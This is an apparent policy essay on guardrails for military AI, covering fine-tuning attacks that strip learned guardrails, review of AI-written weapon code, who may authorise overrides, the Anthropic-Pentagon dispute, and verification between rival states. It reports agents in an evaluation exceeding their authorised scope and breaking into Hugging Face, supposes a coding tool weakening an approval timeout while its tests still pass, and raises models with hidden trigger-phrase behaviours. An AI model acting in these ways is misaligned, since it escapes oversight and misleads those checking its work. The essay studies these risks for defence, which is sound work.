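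However, filtering is a poor fit for Limit C. A chatbot can work well without knowing how to make a pathogen, but a munition has to recognise ambulances to spare them, and someone with the weights could use the same knowledge to attack them. Filtering is better suited to functions that the army never wants a system to perform. For example, a supplier could leave images of people out of the training data for a recogniser meant only for ships. Someone with enough suitable images could still train it to recognise people later.

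Two papers from 2026 are less encouraging. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in the field, because studies use different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently. It offers a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. The tests include harmless fine-tuning as well as deliberate attacks, so they are also relevant to an army's own routine updates. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) reported that simple attacks can defeat added defences of this kind.

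The evidence does not support relying on a learned guardrail once someone else holds the weights and wants to remove it. The guardrail can delay that person and may stop people who lack the skill, the data or a strong motive, but for now it is sensible to assume that a determined and competent holder of the weights can remove it. A developer cannot recall the weights of a published model when somebody finds a better attack, so the defence also has to hold against methods that nobody has invented yet. Future defences may do better, and common tests would make progress easier to recognise.

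The consequences depend on who holds the model's weights. If an enemy copies the model from an unexploded munition and retrains it, the army's own munitions are unaffected, because they reject weights without a valid signature. The enemy could still use the altered recogniser in its own weapons. If an ally buys the munition and controls the signing keys, its engineers can retrain the model and load it. If a company gives an army the weights of a language model that refuses certain requests, the refusals last only until someone in that army with the necessary skill decides to remove them. In the last two cases, the supplier needs a contract or a lock outside the model to make the limit last.

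A supplier can instead keep the weights on its own servers and let the army send requests over a network. The army then cannot retrain the model without the supplier's help, although users can still try to get around its refusals by rewording their requests. This arrangement doesn't suit a munition, which has to work without a network, and it leaves the army dependent on a company that could restrict the service.

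### AI systems that write or change software

AI coding tools combine several of these routes, because they change code and settings and often have write access to the files that programmers use. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) notes that such tools first generated short pieces of code and can now generate nearly complete applications. They can also write tests and review code. If an army uses one tool for all three jobs, a single misunderstanding can cause an error in the code and keep the tests and review from catching it.

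Suppose a tool rewrites the check that makes an approval expire after 60 seconds, and the new version restarts the clock whenever the tracker updates the target's position. The approval then never expires while the tracker is working. The tool's own test checks that the munition accepts a fresh approval but not that it rejects an old one. The new version passes every test and is signed with the official key, and attestation confirms that every munition carries it.

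The Pentagon's instruction of September 2026 requires people to review and approve AI-generated changes to security- or safety-critical functions. The Department of War holds developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires them to check it as rigorously as code that people write. Programmes must also record which AI models and versions they used. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes the wording on accountability to mean that personnel could be held responsible if things go wrong.

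Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, a guidance page for Pentagon software teams, points out that code has a different provenance when an AI agent has written or substantially modified it. If engineers later discover that one version of a tool mishandles time limits, they can use the record of models and versions to find every guardrail that version changed.

The rule leaves several gaps. It does not define "safety-critical", and a limit can depend on code that nobody would label that way. For example, a tool might fix the operator's map display by changing a coordinate-conversion routine that the geofence also uses. The part of the instruction on AI-generated code also doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the development team. It exempts software that the Pentagon funds as research or as a prototype until the software moves into acquisition or operational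 use. Reviewers may then have to check a whole program at once, when its developers want to field it. Pentagon organisations can also request exceptions.

According to GovCIO Media's *Federal Developers Treat AI Like a Junior Engineer*, teams at a US Navy weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, reject about 70 percent of AI-generated code before it reaches production. This shows that review there is more than a formality, but it doesn't show that reviewers catch the changes that weaken guardrails. Suppose ten of 1,000 proposed changes would weaken a guardrail. If reviewers reject 700 changes for reasons unrelated to guardrails, about three of the ten will still get through.

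An army can measure this as it does for operators, by planting faulty changes among ordinary ones. They should include changes to shared routines as well as to files labelled safety-critical. Testers should also vary the number of changes per day, because a tool can produce code much faster than a person can read it.

Review of software changes protects a guardrail only if the coding agent making the changes cannot bypass it. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation exceeded their authorised scope and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, as METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An army that gives a coding agent access to a weapon's software should therefore treat it like any other program with write access. The agent should not be able to change the guardrail, its tests or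 the log, and the build system should reject any change to them that lacks a named reviewer's signature.

To test this arrangement, engineers could give the agent tasks that would be easier if it loosened a limit, such as making the munition hit more targets in a simulator. They would record whether it tried to change the protected files and whether the build system stopped it. If it never tries, the rule of three gives an upper limit on how often that version would try in similar tasks. If it does try, the attempt tests the lock, and the engineers should find out why the agent tried before giving it more work.

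## Who is allowed to switch a guardrail off

The trials described so far test whether people or programs can defeat a guardrail without permission. An army also has to decide who may switch one off. A munition's guardrail can resist every bypass and still offer little protection if the officer who wants to fire can approve their own exception.

### Codes, keys and switches

By 1960 the United States had stationed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some on allied aircraft, and relied on small numbers of American guards to keep allied crews from using them on their own. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered that nuclear weapons in NATO countries be fitted with permissive action links, which are locks inside the weapons that block arming until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. Higher headquarters holds the codes and releases them only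 with an order to use the weapon, so the troops who guard and load a bomb cannot set it off even if they all agree to.

A lock protects a weapon only if its code is handled properly. Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s, claimed in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had set the missiles' launch locks to eight zeros. He said that its generals feared a lock would delay a wartime launch, and that the zeros stayed until 1977. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no Minuteman crew had ever used such a code. The claim remains disputed, but the weakness it describes is real. An eight-digit code has 100 million possible values, but it protects nothing if everyone on the base knows it. An inspector who tested only the lock would find that it worked. A technical standard would therefore also have to cover who chooses the code, and exclude anyone whom the lock slows down.

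Nuclear forces also follow a two-person rule. At least two authorised people must be present whenever anyone has access to a weapon, and each must know enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a Minuteman launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule stops a lone officer who is deranged or has taken a bribe, but it gives less protection against a mistake that both officers make.

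A battle short switch has no such separation. Radar transmitters and other military equipment have interlocks that shut them down when, for example, they overheat. In combat a shutdown can be more dangerous than the heat, so the crew can close a switch that bypasses the interlocks. The people who want the override grant it themselves, within a second. This is reasonable when they mainly risk their own equipment and safety. But lifting a guardrail that protects civilians endangers other people, who have no say in the decision.

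The procedure for lifting such a guardrail should therefore resemble a permissive action link more than a battle short switch, so that one person requests the override and another decides whether to grant it. Suppose that a convoy drives out of the area that Limit A allows. The commander requests a larger area. An officer at another headquarters, whose career does not depend on whether the convoy escapes, checks the new area for hospitals and signs a new mission file. The munition accepts the file only with that officer's signature, only within the range of settings that testers examined, and only for 20 minutes. The log records the request, the reason and both names.

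This takes time, during which the convoy may escape, and jamming may prevent the exchange altogether. The army can approve some overrides in advance, for instance by loading a second, larger box that the commander may open if friendly troops come under fire. Each advance approval gives some of the power back to the person who wants the override, so the army should test the pre-approved settings as thoroughly as the normal ones.

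Dividing authority within a chain of command also doesn't constrain the person at the top. A US president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine and may refuse it if it is plainly unlawful, but not because they think it unwise. A guardrail can bind the president and the defence secretary only if switching it off requires the consent of someone outside the executive branch. In 2026 AI companies and members of Congress both tried to take that role.

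### Overrides on paper

In many authorised overrides, an official signs a waiver that excuses a weapon from a review or a test. The weapon stays the same, but the people using it know less about it than they would have after the review or test.

Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review remains compulsory. The service that wants the weapon must request the waiver from the deputy secretary, which keeps some separation, although both answer to the same defence secretary. The deputy secretary is also so senior that a service will not ask for minor reasons.

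Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made waivers easier in the Pentagon's Artificial Intelligence Strategy, a memo he signed on January 9, 2026. He created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements, including rules on testing and certification, unless Congress has written them into law. He also set a target of fielding the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. He argued that the United States is in a race, and that moving too slowly is a greater risk than using models that do not behave exactly as their developers intended.

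The effect of a 30-day target on a guardrail depends on the use. Testers can put a million questions to a language model in a month, and a trial in which operators review planted mistakes takes a few days. But at 100 test dives a day, a month covers only a tenth of the dives that Limit B requires. The target is aimed mainly at general-purpose models, and it does not prevent testers from continuing after the model is in use, but the first month's users would then rely on a guardrail with a much weaker record.

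The board is a poor example of separation, because its purpose is to remove barriers and it also decides which barriers are worth keeping. Such a board could still leave a useful record if each waiver named the requirement it lifts, the exact software version by its hash, the tests completed and the failure rate they support, the permitted use and an expiry date. A commander learns very little from "Testing waived", but can learn from "Approved for 60 days after 300 dives, which support a failure rate of at most 1 in 100" what risk somebody accepted and who accepted it.

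### Anthropic's two limits

In the January memo, Hegseth also ordered officials to include "any lawful use" terms in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This brought a private negotiation with Anthropic to a head. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reconstructs the events, mostly from undisputed facts.

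US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

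These two limits were procedural guardrails written into a contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and it could not check compliance because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time, and it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that AI makes kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

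The negotiators also discussed exceptions, the part of the dispute most relevant to who may grant an override. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. Michael later described this as a demand for an "approval role" in operational decisions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

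The telephone call separates the person who wants the override from the person who grants it, but it works poorly for fast decisions. The two sides could have agreed in advance on exceptions for urgent cases, such as missile defence. The Pentagon's objection in principle to a company deciding on overrides would have been harder to resolve.

On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of its technology. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology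 but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next day, Michael emailed Anthropic new contract language and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Lin found that email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

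### Could the company alter or disable the model?

The government's main technical argument was in a four-page memo by Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company believed its limits had been crossed. If Anthropic could do this, it would hold a switch that the Pentagon did not control, and troops could lose a tool in combat.

Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon or a contractor. The deployed model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model, which replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and cloud providers have tested it and the Pentagon has approved it. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene.

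The government offered no evidence against this account and, in court, stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic could disrupt a deployed model. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot inspect. The finding is strong by the standards of a lawsuit, but it rests on declarations by Anthropic's own executives rather than an independent technical examination. The Pentagon could obtain better evidence itself by comparing hashes of the model's weights taken on delivery and months later, and by checking its network records for any connection to the company.

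The government's remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide a harmful behaviour in a new model before delivery. Lin noted that the Pentagon tests every model with prompts resembling its intended uses, and that it had not shown why those tests would be inadequate. The concern is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because a model could behave well on a million test prompts and differently when given one rare phrase the testers never tried. But this risk comes with every supplier's model, and neither a hash nor a ban on one company would reveal it.

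### Two rulings on two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. The California case concerned a law that defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin blocked the government's measures on March 26, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On August 27 she ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company did not fit the law's definition. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose a different AI supplier.

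The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, whose definition covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On April 8, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the ban while it considered the case. The court weighed financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

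On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court reasoned mainly that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude's design and operation by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

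The two courts therefore considered different stages of a model's life. Lin focused on whether Anthropic could access a model after deployment. By the time of the appeals ruling, the government had abandoned that claim in that case too, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also pointed to occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had later resolved them. One of these, raised in the California case, involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. It was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement.

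The majority's reasoning mixes two kinds of guardrail. The two limits in dispute were in the contract, while the refusals the court described are learned guardrails in the model. A supplier can impose either kind without the other. Pentagon testers can look for learned guardrails by giving the model requests that the contract permits and counting refusals, which would have measured the extent of the feared problem.

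Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" should cover only deliberate subversion or deception, as the verbs before it do. On the majority's reading, she warned, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions in good faith. National Law Review gives the example of a software provider that can cut off customers who do not pay. The same reading might also cover a munitions maker that added an extra geofence without being asked. Such a company now has a reason to include only the guardrails that the Pentagon has ordered in writing, so the wording of the requirements matters even more.

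On October 13 Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

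For now both rulings stand. Lin's permanent injunction covers one designation, but the other remains in force. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* therefore advises defence contractors to treat the ban as an active requirement. The ban does not extend to the rest of the federal government.

### What OpenAI and Google agreed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It published three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as those in a "social credit" system. The agreement nevertheless allows all lawful purposes. OpenAI said the contract refers to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so a later change in policy would not loosen the limits. This matters because Trump ordered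 a revision of Directive 3000.09 three months later.

OpenAI also described a way to check how its models are used. They run only in the cloud, on a system whose safeguards the company operates, and not on computers inside weapons. OpenAI can run and update classifiers, which are programs that examine requests and answers for prohibited uses, and employees with security clearances take part. By this account, OpenAI has more access to its system in use than Anthropic had to Claude Gov. The Pentagon thus accepted from OpenAI a kind of continuing control that it had wrongly feared from Anthropic.

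The arrangement gives OpenAI evidence that a contractual promise would not, but outsiders have only the company's description and selected passages of the agreement. Amodei dismissed the safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, according to a press report in the California court record. He was a competitor who had just lost the business, so his judgement is weak evidence too. A better test would be to plant prohibited requests among ordinary ones, as in the trials of operators, and count how many the classifiers catch. The harder cases are tasks that look harmless one at a time, such as merging two address lists, because the request does not show how the merged list will be used.

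Press reports in April 2026 described a different arrangement at Google. Its agreement for classified work reportedly allows the government to use its AI for any lawful purpose and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The agreement reportedly also contains language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without "appropriate" human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the reports are accurate, the government decides whether to override a guardrail and Google makes the change.

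| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the account | Court findings, largely undisputed | The company's own description | Press reports |
| Limits on use | Two contractual prohibitions | Three stated limits, tied to existing law and policy | A statement of what the models should not be used for |
| Supplier sees how the model is used | No | Yes, through its classifiers and cleared staff | Not known |
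| Supplier can change safeguards in service | No | Yes | Yes, at the government's request |

Adjustable filters have legitimate uses. A public health agency needs answers about pathogens that a commercial chatbot should refuse, and an army's lawyers need to discuss war crimes. But if one official can have a filter relaxed by asking, the customer effectively controls it. The parties could treat each adjustment like a change to a weapon, with a named requester, a separate approver, a hash of the new settings, a new test and an expiry date. No such procedure appears in the published reports.

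### The case for government control

Hegseth objected that Anthropic's position gave unelected executives a veto over military operations. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can summon a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of a software company. The state is also responsible under the law of war for what its forces do, and it is hard to hold a government responsible for decisions that a supplier controls. The argument applies even if the supplier's values are good, because an army that accepts one company's veto on autonomous weapons may later face another company that objects to defending a particular ally.

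Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the practical version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he worries about the uncertainty that arises when a mission depends on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses. This uncertainty is a problem because replacing a model is slow. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude, and any replacement needs its own tests.

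National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), the June 2026 order that also called for the revision of Directive 3000.09, takes the same approach. Its contract-termination clause writes the government's power to end AI contracts into presidential policy. Federal contracts generally already let agencies terminate for their own convenience, and even Lin accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic. Termination is a cleaner response to a supplier's limit than designating the supplier a security risk, because the two sides part ways. It removes the delivered model without lifting its guardrail, though the threat of termination may persuade the supplier to drop the limit first.

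The weak point in this view is the word "lawful". The Pentagon's own lawyers usually make the initial decision about whether a use is lawful, so the department that wants the override also grants it. They often decide in secret, and the people affected may never learn of it. Where the law does not yet address a practice, as Amodei argued about AI surveillance, "any lawful use" permits it by default.

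### The case for suppliers' limits

Anthropic's best argument, which Amodei made in an email of January 15, is that its proposed limits came from its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in operations. An engine maker publishes a maximum temperature for the same reason. A supplier that knowingly sells a product for a use in which it is unreliable shares responsibility for the result. The government can buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

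This argument supports Anthropic's two limits unequally. Tests can answer, at least in part, whether Claude selects targets reliably. The Pentagon and the company could have agreed on a measure and a failure rate, and agreed to lift the limit once a version passed. No test result would settle whether a government should be able to assemble profiles of millions of its citizens. Reliability matters there too, since a model might collect more than its user intended, but the objection would still apply to a perfectly reliable surveillance system.

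A supplier's limit is also a fragile guardrail, because it lasts only as long as the company is willing to lose the contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors to choose from. Once one of them accepts broader terms, the military has the capability anyway, and the supplier that refused loses any influence over how the military uses it.

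### A floor set by Congress

A law would apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself. Neither a defence secretary's memo nor the Barrier Removal Board could waive it unless Congress had allowed this, and lawmakers would have to argue for its terms in public. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed such a floor in a bill that Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act* summarises. It would prohibit the Pentagon from using AI for

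- launching or detonating nuclear weapons;
- domestic mass surveillance;
- autonomous lethal weapons without human involvement.

Slotkin presents the bill as compatible with rapid adoption and calls on the armed forces to speed up their use of AI that has passed verification and validation.

The nuclear prohibition would be the easiest to verify, because codes and keys already stand between any program and the weapon. Inspectors could check whether software can obtain or enter a code, or send an order that looks genuine. Verifying the surveillance prohibition would require a definition of "mass" and access to logs that the agencies would rather keep secret.

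The third prohibition is less strict than it sounds. Slotkin's office explains that humans should set the "left and right parameters" for lethal force. An officer who draws a box on the map and launches a munition to find and attack targets inside it has arguably set parameters, even though nobody approves the individual targets. So the bill might allow a munition that has Limit A but not Limit B. A law that leaves this open would have the same problem as the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", but courts as well as officials would have to interpret it.

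The more likely route to a law is the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona added a provision to the fiscal year 2027 bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

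Provisions approved in committee are often dropped when the House and Senate negotiate a common text from their separate versions. Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged lawmakers to include strong limits in the 2027 bill. Negotiators were still working when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* described the talks, and the AI provisions were undecided.

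Democrats won majorities in both chambers on November 3 and take over the committees on January 3, 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the present Congress does not finish the bill, the bill lapses and the new Congress, which will probably have more members who favour limits, has to start again. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Even if it became law, someone would need to check compliance. Congress could make that easier by requiring the Pentagon to report every waiver and every lifted guardrail to the congressional defence committees, with the software version, the reason and the name of the official who approved it.

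## Verifying guardrails between rival states

A law passed by Congress would bind the Pentagon but would not reassure a rival government, whose officials cannot read classified test reports or question the people who wrote them. Those officials would want their own evidence that American munitions stay within their limits, and Washington would want the same evidence about the rival's munitions.

Verifying guardrails between rival states is harder than certifying them at home. A domestic test organisation can demand the source code, order new trials and punish a supplier who lies. Foreign inspectors see only what the owner chooses to show, and the owner has good military reasons to show little. An enemy could use knowledge of how a munition recognises trucks to disguise them, and knowledge of its margin for position error to judge how far to push a false satellite signal. Engineers can also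 load different software soon after the inspectors leave.

Attestation alone does not let rival states verify each other's guardrails, because the state that owns the system issues the keys, keeps the registry and holds the test reports for the hashed software.

### A signal that inspectors could measure

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, American and Soviet inspectors had something physical to measure. Fujimoto and Benz describe two Soviet missiles, the banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25, that looked the same from outside but had different warhead configurations. Inspectors told them apart with an instrument that measured neutrons from the warheads, which caused little disruption to the missile units.

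The warheads emitted neutrons whether or not their owner cooperated, so the inspectors did not have to trust a report from the missile's own electronics. The neutron pattern also revealed little about how to build a warhead, and a software update could not turn an SS-25 into an SS-20.

Deleting the code that enforces Limit B, the operator's approval of each target, doesn't change a munition's weight or the heat it gives off. Fujimoto and Benz conclude that AI has no equivalent of the neutron measurement, meaning a reading that independent experts can compare with an objective standard to detect a harmful behaviour before it happens.

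Physical measurement can confirm crude limits. Battery capacity and weight cap a drone's range whatever its software does, so a state can show that its border drones cannot reach a neighbour's capital by building them with small batteries. Inspectors could check this with a scale and a meter and learn almost nothing about the target recogniser. However, small batteries also rule out legitimate missions that need a longer range.

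States can leave a treaty or let it expire even when they can measure compliance well. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile that violated it. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

Proposals for autonomous weapons have to create a signal artificially:

| Method | What the rival learns | What stays secret | What is missing |
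|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurement | Which of two missile types is present | Most of the warhead's design | Nothing, since inspectors used it |
| Sealed engagement records | Nothing until an incident, then the record of one attack | All other attacks | A body that both sides trust to hold the hashes |
| Guarantee chips | Yes or no to an agreed claim, such as "needs a signed approval" | Software, model weights and sensors | A checkable rule, and a chip that a hostile state cannot open or replace |
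| Defence-only weapons | The condition that unlocks the weapon | The rest of the design | A trigger that neither side can fool |

### Sealed records of each attack

In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that states keep a sealed, hashed record of each engagement, which others could check after an incident. The record concerns what people did in one attack, so nobody has to establish in advance everything the weapon could do. For Limit B, the system might work like this:

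1. The control station records the camera image, the operator's login, the approval and the time of the dive.
2. It adds a long random number to each item and hashes the items separately.
3. It sends only the hashes to an international body, which notes when they arrive.
4. If a munition hits a bus and a neighbouring state complains, the body asks for the approval and the time of that attack, hashes them and compares the results with what it received.

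Without the random numbers, a rival could work out the contents of a short item, such as a login, by hashing every possible value until one matched. Because the station hashes each item separately, the state can reveal the approval and withhold the image, which would show how good its cameras are. The station can also send hashes every minute, whether or not there was an attack, so that the number of hashes does not reveal the pace of operations.

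A matching hash proves that nobody has rewritten the record since the body received the hash, but not that the record was true when the station made it. A state whose munitions choose their own targets could program the station to write a false approval in the same second, using a real officer's login. Because jamming can delay the hashes, the rules also have to allow for late arrival, and a headquarters could use a six-hour allowance to falsify the record before sending its hash.

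The state could also refuse to open a record, or attack with a munition that it never registered. In the second case investigators would find no matching hash and would have to show from the debris whose munition it was. The scheme would therefore work best between states that expect to face questions and want to be able to answer them. Recorders, hashes and signed logs are ordinary technology, but no two rivals are publicly known to exchange such records about their attacks.

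### Chips that prove a configuration

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees are meant to let states check guardrails before anything goes wrong. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, an AI chip shares a sealed enclosure with a second processor, the guarantee processor. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can check, encrypt and sign it. If someone opens the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the signing key and can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. The design would be public so that each government could look for hidden weaknesses.

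Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that states could use such chips to prove that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". For Limit B, a state might prove that the chip sends no dive command without approval from a registered key. A rival would receive a signed yes or no without seeing the software.

The chip can verify a signature, but it can't prove that a human approved the target. The owning state holds the approval keys and could put one on a server that signs every target within a millisecond. Inspectors could ask for keys that work only with a fingerprint or a personal card, but the owning state would also issue the cards.

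If a chip only proves its current configuration, its owner can stop answering verification requests and remove the limit. Aarne and Petrie think the arrangement could still be stable if both sides want verification and each can respond in kind when the other quits. A chip that enforces the limit gives a stronger assurance, but someone has to control the rule. If the owner can change it alone, the rival gains little. If changes need the rival's consent, an army at war cannot repair faults in its own weapons without the enemy's approval.

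Each side also has to believe that the other did not hide a weakness in the chip. Aarne and Petrie recall the suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They propose either a joint design or two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, with the device locking down if their outputs differ. The two-processor design might be acceptable in a data centre, but in a missile it would let the rival's processor disable the weapon by producing one wrong output.

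Factories need supervision as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one in every 1,000 finished devices, chosen at random. If an attacker slips in 1,000 compromised chips, the chance that inspectors sample at least one is 63 percent. With 3,000 it is 95 percent, but with 100 it is less than 10 percent. Secretly training a large AI model takes thousands of chips, but a hundred altered drones may be enough for a raid, and this sampling rate would probably miss them.

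The scheme focuses on the most powerful AI chips and leaves small amounts of computing uncovered. A munition's target recogniser can run on a modest chip, so a cheating state could leave the guarantee chip out. Aarne and Petrie call the application to drones "quite speculative". Nobody has yet shown how to turn an arms-control commitment into a rule that a chip can check, how to keep the owner from swapping the chip in wartime, or how to let other states inspect the installation without learning too much about the rest of the weapon.

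### Weapons that can only defend

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could reassure rivals who fear that a large American lead in AI would threaten their survival. Some of the options are political, such as giving Congress stronger powers over the start of a war. One technical option is the "active shield", an idea taken from the engineer Eric Drexler. It is a weapon with built-in limits on its offensive use, such as an interceptor that can fire only after an enemy has attacked.

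They see a partial precedent in permissive action links, although those locks bind the crews and not the state that holds the codes. An active shield has to bind the state itself, which requires more:

- Rivals must be confident that the weapon has the limit, that its owner cannot remove it, and that no replacement weapons without the limit are under construction.
- Weapons of this kind must make up a large enough part of the arsenal, since the owner could otherwise attack with the rest.
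- Neither side may be able to deceive the weapon about whether an attack has happened.

The last condition, that the weapon unlocks only in response to an attack, is the hardest to test because both sides have a reason to defeat it. The owner might feed the weapon false radar data to unlock it for a first strike. An enemy might jam the sensors so that the weapon stays locked during a real attack. Each government would also have a motive to propose a trigger that it secretly knows how to fool. The trigger cannot stay secret either, and a rival who knows that ten incoming missiles unlock the weapon may fire only nine.

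Patell and Guest consider a geofence more promising, because checking position is much simpler than deciding who attacked first. Their example is a Minuteman III missile that disables itself if it enters a rival's airspace. This is Limit A with a foreign government relying on it, which changes what the tests must cover. Testers working for the army need to know whether an enemy can falsify the munition's position. A rival would also need to know whether the owner can falsify it, perhaps with a small transmitter that makes a munition over foreign territory calculate that it is still at home.

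Patell and Guest describe the mechanism as speculative and far outside ordinary security policy. They think it is worth studying because a rival may not need certainty. If a defensive strike with these weapons would probably work and a first strike would probably fail, the rival already has less reason to attack early.

### The second fleet

All of these methods apply only to weapons that a state declares. By checking a random sample, inspectors can put an upper bound on the share of altered munitions in the declared stock, but the sample would not reveal another 5,000 munitions in an undeclared warehouse.

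Nuclear inspectors had an advantage here too. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear weapons need large, expensive facilities, while AI is digital and can advance in small laboratories. A drone factory looks much like any other electronics factory. Aarne and Petrie also worry that armies could convert civilian drones, and they expect intelligence agencies to do much of the searching. Patell and Guest note that a parallel fleet costs money, which discourages cheating a little. They also suggest a harsher remedy, in which some of a state's existing weapons would lock automatically if unrestricted ones were discovered. A state that accepted this would have to trust the detector completely, since forged evidence could lock its weapons.

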